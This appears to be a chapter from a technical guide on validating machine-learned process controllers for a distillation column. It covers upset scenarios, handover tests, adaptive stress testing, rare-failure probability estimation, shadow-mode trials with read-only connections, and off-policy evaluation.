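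Incident reports also show sequences of upsets that a study of one section at a time could miss. Bernard (2007), in *Analysis of a Propylene Refrigeration Compressor Trip with Dynamic Simulation*, found from earlier incidents at NOVA Chemicals that a refrigeration compressor tripped 5 to 10 minutes after another compressor did. Bernard then simulated the resulting loss of heat load in a dynamic model to test whether a level controller's tuning was to blame.

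The alarm history can reveal near misses that nobody reported. An engineer could search for every period with more than ten alarms in ten minutes and look at what the operators did next. Operators also remember faults that have no alarm of their own, like the broken cooler belt. The engineer could ask them when they last switched off the existing advanced control, and why.

Ten single faults make 45 pairs and 120 triples, not counting differences in timing. OperAItor included seven pairs and three triples. The most useful pairs either have a common cause, such as a power dip that stops two pumps, or combine an upset with a hidden fault that it exposes, such as a standby pump that will not start. Pairs in which a faulty sensor hides the upset also belong in the set. Search algorithms can later look for combinations that nobody thought of.

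### Handling the upset or handing over

For each scenario, the team must decide whether the controller has to handle the upset or hand over control cleanly. Handling the upset can keep the plant producing, and some controllers are built to do this, such as the one for Shell's Scotford site that manages a column that has lost its feed. But a test of how the controller handles an upset relies on simulated temperatures and pressures, so it is only as accurate as the simulator is for that upset.

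A handover test checks whether the controller recognises the signals, stops in time and leaves the valve in a position from which the fallback can take over. Like an alarm test, it needs only a rough model, so it can cover even flooding that the simulator cannot calculate.

The disadvantage of handing over control is that something or someone else then has to deal with the upset, possibly within seven minutes. The old PID loop may not be able to, so the scenario should specify whether control passes to that loop, an operator or a fixed sequence in the DCS that cuts the steam. A controller could also pass every handover test by handing over at the slightest disturbance, so the test set needs some upsets that the controller must handle itself.

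A cautious rule is to require the learned controller to handle an upset only when engineers have checked the simulator against a recording of a similar upset, or when the upset stays within the range of the step tests. In all other upsets, the controller should hand over to an operator early. If the operator would not have enough time, it should hand over to the fixed sequence, which engineers can read and test like other control software.

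The table applies this rule to the example column, with illustrative numbers.

| Initiating event | Compounding fault | Expected controller action | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed rises by 10% in ten minutes | Lighter component in the feed falls from 50% to 45% | Handles the upset by adjusting the steam | Tray temperature back within 1 °C of its setpoint in an hour; pressure always below 1.7 bar |
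| Reflux pump trips | Standby pump does not start | Hands over to the fixed sequence | Handover within one minute; no increase in steam after the trip |
| Cooling water flow halves | Pressure transmitter reads 0.1 bar low | Hands over to the fixed sequence when the pressure and top temperature disagree | Handover before the true pressure reaches 1.7 bar |
| Tray temperature sensor drifts down by 1 °C an hour | Feed rises by 10% | Raises an alarm and hands over to the operator, with the valve held still | Handover before the reading is 2 °C wrong |
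| Column floods | Tray temperature falls, which would normally call for more steam | Hands over to the fixed sequence when the pressure drop across the trays passes its limit | No increase in steam after that point |
| Startup from cold | Bottom level reading is stuck at a normal value | Stays in standby | No command reaches the valve, even if an operator tries to switch the controller on early |
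| Planned shutdown | Operator forgets to switch the controller off | Hands over to the operator when the feed drops below 5 tonnes an hour | No increase in steam as the column cools |
| Power dip stops the reflux and cooling-water pumps together | The controller's computer restarts | Stays in standby while the fixed sequence and interlocks act | No command after the restart |

In the cooling-water scenario, the pass condition has to use the simulator's true pressure. With the transmitter reading 0.1 bar low, a fallback set to take over at 1.7 bar would not act until the true pressure reached the 1.8 bar limit. The top temperature gives an independent warning, because the liquid there boils at a higher temperature as the pressure rises.

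## Searching for failures and estimating how likely they are

The column's scenario table contains only upsets that somebody thought of. A computer program can try far more combinations of disturbances and search for ones that make the controller fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes three tasks for such a program. Let x be a sequence of disturbances over one simulated run, and p(x) its likelihood in the real environment. Falsification looks for any x that makes the controller fail, and most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing x with the highest p(x). Both produce examples that an engineer can inspect. Failure probability estimation computes the chance that a run fails when disturbances occur as often as they do in the real environment.

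### Minimising a robustness score

Random trials waste nearly every run when failures are rare, so falsification needs a score for how close each run came to failing. This score is called the robustness. For the column's pressure limit it could be

ρ(x) = min over t of (1.8 − P(t))

where P(t) is the pressure in bar. A run that peaks at 1.74 bar scores 0.06, and one that peaks at 1.83 bar scores −0.03, which is a failure. An optimiser proposes a disturbance sequence, runs the simulator, reads the score and proposes another sequence, concentrating on the kinds that scored low. It stops when it finds a score below zero or runs out of time.

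How the disturbances are described largely determines how hard the search is. If four quantities can change every minute for eight hours, x contains 1,920 numbers, but it contains only 12 if each quantity has a single disturbance described by its start time, size and duration. The shorter description makes the search much easier, but it excludes cases such as two feed changes in a row.

When there are several limits, the units of the margins also matter. A temperature margin of 1 °C is numerically larger than a pressure margin of 0.4 bar, but the temperature may be much closer to causing trouble. Corso and colleagues suggest normalising the variables, for example by dividing each margin by the width of that variable's normal operating range.

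Falsification may return a disturbance sequence that no plant would ever experience, because almost any controller fails if the disturbances are violent enough. It also tends to converge on a single failure, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out. A team can exclude each failure it finds and search again, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that the controller is safe. Formal verification can prove safety for a mathematical model, though Corso and colleagues note that it often doesn't scale to large systems. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers both approaches.

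### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing deals with the first weakness by looking for likely failures. A second learning agent chooses the disturbances, and its reward depends on how likely they are as well as on whether the controller fails. On the column, the loop would work like this:

1. The program resets the simulator to a starting state.
2. The agent picks the next minute's disturbances, such as a change in feed rate and an error in a sensor.
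3. The simulator advances by one minute, and the learned controller responds to the new measurements.
4. The agent receives log p(x), the logarithm of the likelihood of the disturbances it picked. Unlikely choices therefore cost it more.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the pressure passes 1.8 bar or eight hours have gone by. The agent then receives a large reward R for a failure, or a penalty d equal to the distance by which the run missed one.
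6. The agent updates its estimates of which choices pay off and starts again. The program keeps the best sequence so far.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among failing runs the most likely one scores highest. If only the feed rate varies, and each minute's deviation is drawn independently from a normal distribution, a deviation of z standard deviations scores −z²/2, apart from a constant. Ten minutes at 3 standard deviations score −45, and twenty minutes at 1.5 score −22.5. If both sequences push the pressure past its limit, the agent chooses the second, which is e^22.5, or about 6 billion, times as likely. R has to be large enough to outweigh these negative scores, because if it were zero, the agent would score highest by leaving the column undisturbed.

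Assuming that minutes are independent can badly distort the ranking. A tanker of unusual feed changes the composition for hours. If the program treats those hours as hundreds of separate coincidences, it assigns the upset a probability near zero, and the agent avoids it even if it happens every month. The team should model the delivery as one event with its own probability.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The researchers had the software only as a sealed program with a hidden internal state, so their agent chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly.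 The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so an engineer can replay any failure.

The agent used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices. The search spends most of its runs on branches that have scored well, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. It found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain random simulation given the same computing time found none.

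The encounters were of a kind likely to end in a near collision, and the agent then steered them towards one, so the 18% is not a failure probability. A separate evaluation of a later prototype, on nearly six million simulated encounters, estimated this probability at about 1 in 5,700.

One of the failures came from a real design fault. Three aircraft each received conflicting coordination messages from the other two, and the software commanded all three to climb at the same rate, which did not separate them. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it, but the search used no information about it, so finding it is good evidence that the method can uncover real faults.

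Lee and colleagues also ran two collision-avoidance systems side by side and rewarded the agent only when one failed and the other did not. In 10 of 2,700 starting encounters, they found failures of ACAS X that the older system, TCAS, avoided. When they searched for the opposite, they found TCAS failures that ACAS X avoided in 22. A plant could use the same method to look for upsets that the existing controller handles and the learned one does not. After retraining, the previous version of the policy can serve as the baseline.

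The search would be harder on a column. Each aircraft encounter had at most 50 one-second steps, while an eight-hour run with a choice every minute has 480 steps. Column runs also take longer to simulate, so a team may have to let the agent choose less often or start its runs shortly before a known upset.

### Plain Monte Carlo, importance sampling and subset simulation

To estimate a probability by plain Monte Carlo, a team draws N disturbance sequences at their natural frequencies, runs them all and divides the number of failures by N. If the true probability is p, the relative standard error of the estimate is

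√((1 − p) / (pN))

If the probability of failure p is 1 in 100,000, estimating it with a relative error of 10% requires N = 0.99999 / (0.00001 × 0.01), or about 10 million runs, of which about 100 would fail. On a simulator 50 times faster than the plant, an eight-hour run takes 9.6 minutes, so one computer would need about 183 years to complete them all.

Importance sampling draws dangerous disturbances more often than they occur and then corrects for this. If q(x) is the likelihood of drawing x in the test, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

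estimate = (1/N) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the failing runs

Suppose the column's failure depends on one disturbance, the size of a feed surge, which is normally distributed. The column fails whenever the surge exceeds 4.26 standard deviations, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the team draws surges from a normal distribution centred on 4.26 instead of zero, about half of its runs fail, and about 480 runs are enough to estimate the failure probability with a relative error of 10%.

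That example is unusually favourable because the team already knows where the failures are. If an equally large drop in feed also made the column fail, by emptying the bottom and running the pump dry, the true probability would be 2 in 100,000. The 480 runs would almost certainly include no such drops, so the estimate would still be about 1 in 100,000. Its error bar would not show that half the failures had been missed. The cross-entropy method tries to find a good q automatically by repeatedly shifting it towards the worst runs so far. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) warns that it may fail when there are several separate kinds of failure or many disturbance variables.

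Subset simulation splits one rare event into a chain of more common ones. Let F₁ be the event that the pressure passes a fairly low threshold, F₂ that it passes a higher one, and so on up to F₅, a pressure above 1.8 bar. Then

p = P(F₁) · P(F₂|F₁) · P(F₃|F₂) · P(F₄|F₃) · P(F₅|F₄)

If each of the five factors is 0.1, p is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The team starts with ordinary random runs and sets the first threshold at the peak pressure that the worst tenth exceeded, perhaps 1.62 bar. It then makes small random changes to the disturbances in that worst tenth and keeps only changes that leave the peak above 1.62 bar. An acceptance rule also rejects some changes that produce less likely disturbances, so that the disturbances keep their natural relative frequencies. The worst tenth of the new runs sets the next threshold, and the team repeats these steps until the threshold reaches 1.8 bar.

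With n runs at each level, the estimate of each factor of 0.1 has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1n), or 9/n. If the levels are independent, the squared errors of all five add up to about 45/n. For a total relative error of 10%, 45/n must equal 0.01, so n is 4,500 and the five levels take 22,500 runs, about 440 times fewer than plain Monte Carlo.

The real saving is smaller because runs made by altering earlier runs resemble each other. If this similarity quadruples the squared error at each of the last four levels, the total becomes (9 + 4 × 36)/n. That requires 15,300 runs per level and 76,500 in all, which is still a saving of about 130 times.

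| Method | Runs for 10% relative error | Time on one computer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 10 million | 183 years | A smaller budget may produce no failures to count |
| Importance sampling, one disturbance and a known failure region | 480 | 3 days | It can miss a second kind of failure |
| Subset simulation, independent runs | 22,500 | 150 days | It can miss failures that have no near misses |
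| Subset simulation, similar runs | 76,500 | 17 months | The same, and the error is harder to judge |

Failures without near misses are a particular concern with learned controllers. A policy might hold the pressure at 1.5 bar for every feed down to 38% of the lighter component and then open the steam valve fully at 37%. The high-pressure runs in the early levels would not lead towards that failure. A falsification search that varies the feed composition directly is more likely to find it, so it makes sense to search for failures before estimating their probability.

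### What 150,000 clean runs guarantee

A team that needs only an upper limit on the failure probability can use a simpler calculation. In *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026) trained a neural network to imitate a model predictive controller and its state estimator on a simulated chemical reactor. The network sets the cooling jacket's temperature every half hour to bring a reactant's concentration to its target. It calculates each move more than 3,000 times faster than the original controller.

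Xie and colleagues ran the network in 150,000 simulated closed-loop experiments. In each one they checked whether the reactor stayed within its temperature and concentration limits and whether it met a mathematical condition for settling near the target. Every run passed both checks. They conclude with 99.9999% confidence that a new run has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating the limits. They give the same bound, with the same confidence, for failing the settling condition.

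This is the 3/T bound with runs in place of time: if the true probability of a violation were above ε, the chance of N independent clean runs would be below e^(−εN). To keep the total risk of a wrong conclusion below δ when checking M properties, the team needs

N ≥ ln(M/δ) / ε

With ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.000001 and M = 2, N is 145,087, which the 150,000 runs exceed.

The 99.9999% refers to the test procedure, not to the share of runs that are safe. If a controller's violation probability were above 1 in 10,000, a procedure like this would wrongly pass it at most once in a million times. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would still allow a violation about every 27 years in a plant that made one such change of target every day.

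The formula comes from Karg and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, who used it to compare several controllers on the same runs. M is then the number of controllers, and because it appears inside a logarithm, testing more of them requires few extra runs. For one property, testing ten versions instead of one raises the requirement from about 138,000 runs to 161,000. Karg and colleagues also allow a set number of failed runs. With Xie and colleagues' settings, allowing one failure would require about 209,000 runs. The team has to choose the number of allowed failures before testing starts. If it repairs the controller after a failure, it needs new random runs, because the repair may have fitted the controller to the old ones.

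The bound applies only to the distribution the runs were drawn from. Xie and colleagues varied the starting state, the initial target and the measurement noise, which never exceeded 0.04 concentration units. The feed, the reaction rate and the cooling always matched the model, and no sensor or valve failed. The starting procedure also brought the reactor close to a steady state before the network took over. The result is strong evidence that the network handles ordinary target changes in that simulator, but it isn't evidence about upsets.

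It also applies to only one network. Xie and colleagues used the same training method to imitate a controller with a much shorter planning horizon. The new network failed to reach the target from 691 of 2,000 starting states, although it did slightly better than the controller it imitated.

If the plant differs from the simulator, the real failure probability can be far above the bound. Suppose 99% of real runs follow the simulated distribution and 1% include something it left out, such as a sticking valve. If the controller fails in all of that 1%, the overall failure probability could be as high as 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01, or about 1%, which is 100 times the stated limit. More simulated runs from the same distribution would not change this. At 95% confidence, Xie and colleagues would have needed only about 37,000 of their 150,000 runs. It would probably be more useful to a plant to use the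 other 113,000 to test varied feeds, valve faults and the parameter ranges from the mismatch tests.

### Errors in the physics and the assumed frequencies

All these estimates depend on the simulator's physics and on the assumed frequency of each disturbance. When failures are rare, the estimates are extremely sensitive to both, and errors in either can matter far more than a 10% sampling error. In the feed-surge example, the column failed when the surge exceeded 4.26 standard deviations. If the real feed varies 20% more than the team assumed, the failure probability is 19 times the estimate. If the feed assumption is right but a fouled condenser lowers the failure point to 3.5 standard deviations, the probability is 23 times the estimate.

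A report can at least separate the two sources of error. For distinct kinds of upset, the expected number of failures a year is

Σ fᵢ · P(failure | upset i)

where fᵢ is how often upset i occurs. Suppose the reflux pump trips 0.5 times a year and the controller fails in 2% of simulated trips, while cooling fails 0.1 times a year and the controller fails in 20% of those cases. The total is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 failures a year. If maintenance records later show one pump trip a year, the team can correct the total to 0.04 without repeating any simulations. The 2% and 20% still depend on the simulator, so the report should give a range for each, based on runs with different model parameters.

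### Checking whether a found failure is plausible

A failure found in simulation is useful even when nobody knows how often it would occur. Engineers only need to establish that it could happen in the real plant, and they can often do this from equipment data and plant records without relying on the simulator. This check is essential because a search program rewarded for finding failures will find those caused by simulator errors as readily as those caused by weaknesses in the controller.

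Lee and colleagues sorted their aircraft failures by hand. In some, the pilot first manoeuvred hard against the instruction, which pilots do not normally do. In others, an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another one flying level. Lee and colleagues judged these sudden climbs and dives to be even rarer in practice than in the simulator, because it left out the earlier warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic. In one case, they could not tell whether the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

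For the column, a process engineer and an operator could check each failure as follows:

1. Replay the run with half the time step. If the failure disappears, it was probably a numerical error.
2. Check that mass and energy balance throughout, and that every part of the model stayed within its valid range.
3. Compare the speed and size of each disturbance with the equipment and the plant's records.
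4. Remove the disturbances one at a time until the controller no longer fails, to find the smallest set that causes the failure.
5. Look for a common cause that would make those disturbances occur together.
6. Repeat the run on a second simulator, if there is one, and with the incumbent controller.

The examples below show how the results might look.

| Failure found by the search | What the check shows | Action |
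|---|---|---|
| Lighter component falls from 50% to 35% in one minute, and the pressure passes 1.8 bar | A mixed feed tank upstream holds four hours of feed, so the change cannot be that fast | Repeat with the change spread over several hours |
| Cooling water flow halves while the pressure transmitter freezes | Both depend on the same electrical panel | Add the case to the scenario table and correct the controller or its handover rule |
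| Pressure jumps for one second after a valve move | The jump disappears with a shorter time step | Repair the simulator and search again |
| Controller adds steam while the column floods | The tray model is outside its valid range | Treat as unresolved, and test that the controller hands over before flooding starts |

Reviewers may be tempted to dismiss awkward results. Before the Texas City explosion, a reviewer might well have called a distillation column filled to 48 metres implausible. Reviewers should therefore reject a failure only if they can give a specific physical reason, such as the volume of the feed tank, and someone outside the project signs the rejection. They should not reject a failure just because it has never happened at the plant, since the search is meant to find events that have not yet happened there.

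## Running the controller in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the learned controller calculates its moves from the plant's live data while the existing controller keeps running the column. These data include real disturbances, whereas the disturbances in a simulated test come from assumptions about the plant.

### A connection that cannot write

The connection to the plant has to be read-only. The NAMUR Open Architecture is designed for this, adding a second data channel for monitoring and optimisation without affecting the automation system. PROCESS Worldwide's *New Namur Recommendation* describes the security gateway on that channel, which must let data out without weakening the protection of the core controls. CPP's *Implementation of the NOA concept* compares the arrangement to a data diode, which lets data out but gives no access to the process.

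Withholding write permission at the DCS until the shadow run is over is safer than relying on a setting in the learned controller's own software, because an update can change that setting. The *Deployment Checklist* from Acaysia, which supplies reactor controllers, tells the installer to verify write access to the control outputs before shadow mode begins. Presumably, only software settings then keep the controller from moving a valve during the trial.

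To confirm that the block works, a tester can log in with the controller's account and try to write a harmless value to a spare DCS point. The DCS should refuse the write and record the attempt. At the end of the run, the DCS event log should contain no changes made by that account. Ali and colleagues similarly verified two independent read-only gates in their hotel system and found that none of the commands written to the building's controls came from the learned controller.

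The software must be the exact version that will later go live. Blocking writes at the DCS also helps here, because the controller then needs no special shadow version. On Acaysia's checklist, the model trains during the shadow phase, so the early weeks of the log come from a different model than the one that moves to the next phase. The team should freeze the model once training ends and count the shadow period from that point. This is harder for the newer hotel controller, which trains every night. Ali and colleagues score the exact file that would replace the current policy, but only on Sundays held back from training, and a hotel may be used differently midweek.

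Each row of the log needs every measurement's value, quality flag, measurement time and arrival time; the software version; the raw command and the command after the limiter; the calculation time; the incumbent's command; and the measured valve position. An engineer can then run the same software version on another computer with a day of logged inputs. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the log lacks something that the controller depends on. Timing errors are easy to make, and tests of the hotel system revealed that the software had recorded a reward one step too early.

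### What the hotel log showed

Engineers can use a shadow log to check whether the inputs are valid, whether the controller responds in time, whether its moves are in a sensible direction and within limits, and where they differ from the existing controller's. Ali and colleagues have run a frozen version of their policy in shadow mode on 104 air-conditioning units since 19 September 2026, and their first observations cover most of these points.

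Speed was no problem, since each round of decisions took only 172 to 188 milliseconds.

The recommended valve position rose with room temperature (correlation +0.55), as it should for cooling. But the policy's inputs also include the current valve position and a hint from a PID controller, so part of the correlation may come from copying the existing controller. A team can test for this by raising only the temperature in a logged row by 1 °C and running the policy again. The recommended valve position should rise.

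The most useful finding is that the policy's output jumped between the extremes ("bang-bang") on a type of fan-coil unit it had never trained on. Fan-coil units blow room air over a cold coil, and this type measures only room temperature. In closed-loop mode, these jumps could have worn out valves and made rooms alternately cold and warm. Ali and colleagues also report that the 10-point limit on each change barely took effect, and that the mean change was 5.6 points. This is hard to reconcile with on-off commands, since most of the 104 units are fan-coil units. Separate figures for each type of unit would help.

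The log also revealed a flaw in the training data. The fan was off in 23% of the fan-coil cycles, but the training records showed these units as always on. The error matters because opening the valve does little to change a room's temperature when no air is moving over the coil.

Energy data are still missing because the meter has not been repaired. Without them, the team cannot assess savings, and the policy's commands may also be affected because energy is one of its inputs. The policy may behave differently once the meter works, so the team should treat the repair as the start of a new shadow run.

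### The plant responds to the incumbent

None of these checks shows what would have happened if the learned controller's moves had reached the plant. Suppose the tray temperature is 0.4 °C too low. The incumbent controller opens the steam valve by 1 point, the learned controller would have opened it by 1.3, and the temperature recovers. Engineers cannot tell from the log whether 1.3 points would have worked better, because the column responded only to the 1-point move.

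An unstable controller can therefore produce a perfect shadow log. The controller in the gain example ignored dead time and made the temperature swing more and more widely. In shadow mode, the incumbent would keep the temperature steady. Whenever the temperature drifted low, the learned controller would promptly recommend a little more steam, within its limits. The swings arise only when the learned controller has to respond to the effects of its own earlier moves.

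The incumbent also determines which conditions appear in the log. If the learned controller is meant to save steam by running closer to the purity limit, the log will contain few of its decisions near that limit, because the incumbent stays away from it. During an upset, only the learned controller's first few recommendations respond to the upset alone, since the incumbent soon starts to stabilize the plant and later recommendations respond to the effects of that too.

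### A tank that never responds

A controller with memory can also give misleading results in shadow mode. Take the tank from the simulator example, with a cross-section of 2 m², and suppose the controllers adjust its inlet valve. At 50% open, the valve lets in 0.6 m³ a minute. The level should be 1 m, but the incumbent uses only proportional control, which leaves a lasting offset, and the level stays at 0.9 m. A controller in shadow calculates a new valve position every minute from

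u(k) = u(k−1) + Kp·(e(k) − e(k−1)) + Ki·e(k)·Δt

where e is the setpoint minus the level, Kp is 100 points per metre and Ki is 20 points per metre per minute. While the level is steady, the Kp term is zero and the Ki term adds 20 × 0.1 = 2 points a minute.

If the plant carried out the first move, the extra inflow would raise the level by about 0.012 m in the next minute, and the controller would then add only about 0.6 points. In shadow mode the level does not move, so the controller keeps adding 2 points to its own last command.

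| Minutes in shadow | Actual valve position | Command if u(k−1) is the controller's own last command | Command if u(k−1) is the measured valve position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| 10 | 50% | 70% | 52% |
| 25 | 50% | 100% | 52% |
| 60 | 50% | 170% | 52% |

This is integral windup. If the incumbent then lets the level rise to 1.05 m, the controller's output will stay at fully open for almost an hour, even though the tank is overfull. A reviewer might reject a good controller because of this. If someone switched the controller on after 25 minutes, the valve would jump from 50 to 100%.

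Feeding back the executed action fixes this, as the last column shows. The course notes *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* do this by using the measured valve position as the previous command. Limiting the command to 100% would stop it from reaching 170%, but it would still be 50 percentage points away from the real valve position.

Ordinary control equipment does much the same to keep the output from jumping when control switches. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a PID block that recalculates its integral term to match an output set by hand. *A Minimum-Footprint Implementation of Discrete-Time ADRC* (2021) describes running a disabled controller with its output tied to the output actually applied, so that its internal state settles before it takes over. ICALEPCS's *Virtual Commissioning for Advanced Control* (2023) describes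 a similar tracking value for switching between an MPC and PID loops.

A learned policy may have no integral term to reset, so the team has to find every input that represents a past action. The hotel policy stores its last twenty steps, including the actions, and its limiter measures each change from the last executed command, whichever controller issued it.

With this remedy, each logged command is a first move from wherever the incumbent has put the valve, so the commands do not form a sequence that the controller would have followed. In the table, the corrected command stays at 52% for an hour, which would suggest no valve travel if read as a sequence. The remedy also puts the incumbent's actions in the policy's memory, and these may differ from those it was trained on.

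### Letting the controller's own model fill the gap

Some researchers estimate the missing outcome with a model. Wu, Cao and Cao (2025), in *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes*, did this for a rotating drum in a cigarette factory, where steam and water condition tobacco leaves. They call their method "advisor mode", although no operator saw the advice. It is a replay of 16 recorded batches, and each step works like this:

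1. The program reads the recorded temperatures and outlet moisture.
2. The controller, an MPC with a learned model, recommends its moves, which must stay within about 10% of the recorded ones.
3. The same learned model predicts the next readings as if the plant had carried out the recommendation.
4. The program discards the prediction as a starting point and continues from the next recorded readings.

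The researchers then compared the process capability index, Cpk, of the predictions with that of the real readings:

Cpk = min((USL − μ)/3σ, (μ − LSL)/3σ)

Here USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits, μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. A higher Cpk means the product stays more safely within its limits. The predicted Cpk was generally higher for all three quality measurements. Wu and colleagues conclude that the controller has substantial potential.

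The comparison favours the controller in two ways. The controller chooses its moves using the same model that is used to evaluate them, so if the model overestimates the effect of water on moisture, the controller's results look better than they should. The predictions also leave out sensor noise and unforeseeable disturbances, so they vary less than real readings. Suppose the moisture limits are 1 percentage point either side of the target and the real readings have a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a Cpk of 0.67. If the predictable part of the variation has a standard deviation of only 0.4, a perfect prediction of the recorded operation would have a Cpk of 0.83, a 25% improvement with no change to the moves. A fairer test would compare predictions for the recommended moves with predictions for the recorded ones.

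The replay also predicts only one step ahead, so it cannot reveal oscillation. As written, the optimisation treats the incoming tobacco's moisture as one of the seven inputs it can choose, although the controller cannot change it. The 10% limit is a sensible precaution because it keeps the advice close to actions for which data exist. But the study provides evidence only of the gain predicted by the model, and a plant would need other evidence before expecting the same gain.

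### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate a new controller's performance from the old one's records without a model of the plant. Bloor and colleagues give the basic formula, which uses importance weights like those for rare failures:

Ĵ(π) = (1/M) · Σ Gₘ · Π [π(uₜ|xₜ) / π_β(uₜ|xₜ)]

The sum is over M recorded periods, and Gₘ is the total cost of period m. The product is over every decision in that period. Each factor is the probability that the new controller π would choose the recorded action u in state x, divided by the probability that the old controller π_β would.

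Suppose that when the tray was slightly cold, operators randomly opened the steam valve by 2 points 80% of the time and by 4 points 20% of the time. The learned controller always chooses 4 points. Each record of a 4-point move then has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the other records have a weight of zero. Out of 100 records, about 20 count, and the estimate is roughly their average cost. This estimate is reasonable for a single decision. But over ten such decisions, only about one recorded sequence in 10 million would match the learned controller at every step, and it would have a weight of nearly 10 million.

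Most plant controllers do not choose at random. If a PID loop always opens the valve by 2 points in a given situation and the learned controller always chooses 4, every weight is zero. The formula then gives a cost of zero, as if the learned controller were perfect. If the two always agree, every weight is 1, and the formula returns the incumbent's performance. Bloor and colleagues conclude that the method needs further development before process plants can rely on it. They add that it assumes the plant does not change, so records from before the reboiler fouled may no longer apply.

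A better formula cannot make up for data that nobody recorded. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) states that existing methods cannot evaluate new actions when the old policy is fully deterministic. It compensates with data from other domains, such as other hospitals. A company with several similar columns could try the same if it could show that they respond alike. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) instead uses the randomness of people's clicks, which has no obvious equivalent in a column. Dropping or capping extreme weights can steady an estimate, but *DOLCE* (2025) warns that this typically changes the population under study. On a plant, the result might then describe only the moments when both controllers would act similarly.

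Where the old actions did vary, a team should check how much data effectively contributes to the estimate. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) describes the effective sample size as a common check. The usual formula is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each record. If 990 records have a weight of 0.1 and ten have a weight of 50, the effective sample size is only about 14, even though there are 1,000 records.

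The owner can also create the missing variation, for example by having the DCS add −1, 0 or +1 point to the steam valve at random every hour and log each change. The probabilities are then known, and the records can be used to make estimates for moves within that range. However, a record that matches over ten decisions would still have a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, so the method suits short periods. It also disturbs the plant slightly, so it needs the same approval as a step test.

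Fitted Q evaluation uses the records to fit a function that predicts future reward from a state and an action, then applies that function to the learned controller's actions. This avoids multiplying weights, but the function has to extrapolate for actions that the incumbent never took. Ali and colleagues calculate this score but treat it as "directional only".

### Five levels of evidence

Ali and colleagues separate five kinds of evaluation by what each can establish.

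| Level | What the team does | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paired simulation | Runs both controllers from the same starting states in a surrogate | The surrogate |
| 2. Offline scores | Compares the policy with records from held-out days | The policy's relation to the data |
| 3. Shadow running | Compares the logged advice with what happened | The advice |
| 4. Active pilot | Lets the controller move the valves | Comfort and energy use |
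| 5. Certified savings | Compares metered energy with an independent baseline | Savings |

They conclude that work up to the third level can show that a controller is fit to take control, but only an active pilot can show that it performs better than the incumbent. The second half is right, because the new controller's actions have no effect on recorded data or on a building that the incumbent still controls.

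The first half needs more support. Ali and colleagues base it on a replay of sixty days of data, which took 2.5 days on the hotel's computer. The results they describe come mainly from an early version, whose commands drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the incumbent's. Finding this drift in a replay was valuable, but it does not show that the later version is fit. Shadow running also cannot test stability, so "fit" can only mean something modest here, such as that the software works and individual moves are sensible.

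Their system's rule for leaving shadow mode is much weaker than their reasoning about evidence calls for. The system can promote a unit after five hours if the predicted rate of violations is below 40%. Five hours contain only 60 decisions, which could all come from one quiet night. The rule is not the only safeguard, because a unit must also have "live" status before the system writes to its valve.

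### When to end the shadow run

Acaysia's checklist requires a model accuracy above 95% but doesn't specify which measurement the model should predict, how far ahead, or how to calculate the accuracy. For a tray at 110 °C, a 5% error is 5.5 °C if calculated in Celsius and 19 °C if calculated in kelvin. A model that always predicted 110 °C would pass on any normal day. If 95% means the share of predictions within some tolerance, the model could be badly wrong for 8.4 hours a week, which might include every upset.

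Even a well-defined accuracy figure would not show whether the valve controller makes good moves. The hotel's separate temperature forecaster would probably pass, because its average percentage errors were 0.45 to 1.83% five minutes ahead. The figure also would not reveal a wrong sign for the effect of a valve, as in the hotel surrogate. A useful criterion for the column would require a frozen model to predict tray temperature an hour ahead with a mean error below 0.5 °C, to beat a forecast of no change, and to meet a separate limit during disturbances.

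The controller itself needs its own exit criteria. These are illustrative, for a controller that acts once a minute.

| Check | Condition for leaving shadow mode |
|---|---|
| Write protection | The DCS refused every test write, and its log shows no change by the controller |
| Inputs | All valid in at least 99.5% of cycles, with the correct response to every gap |
| Speed | Every answer within 20 seconds |
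| Direction | In 500 logged rows, lowering only the temperature input by 1 °C always raises the steam command, by 1 to 4 points |
| Limits | Raw command outside 30–70% in fewer than 1% of cycles, with each case explained |
| Replay | The same version reproduces every logged command |
| Disagreement | An operator and a process engineer review the 50 largest differences from the incumbent and find no unsafe move |

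The reviewers should see each pair of moves without knowing which controller made which. High agreement should not be a goal in itself, because a controller that always agrees with the incumbent offers no improvement. Acaysia also requires the operations team to be comfortable with the system, and *LC-Opt* describes its planned shadow phase as a way to build trust. Operators' confidence matters for the next stage, but they may trust a controller because its moves resemble their own, which is not evidence that it is stable.

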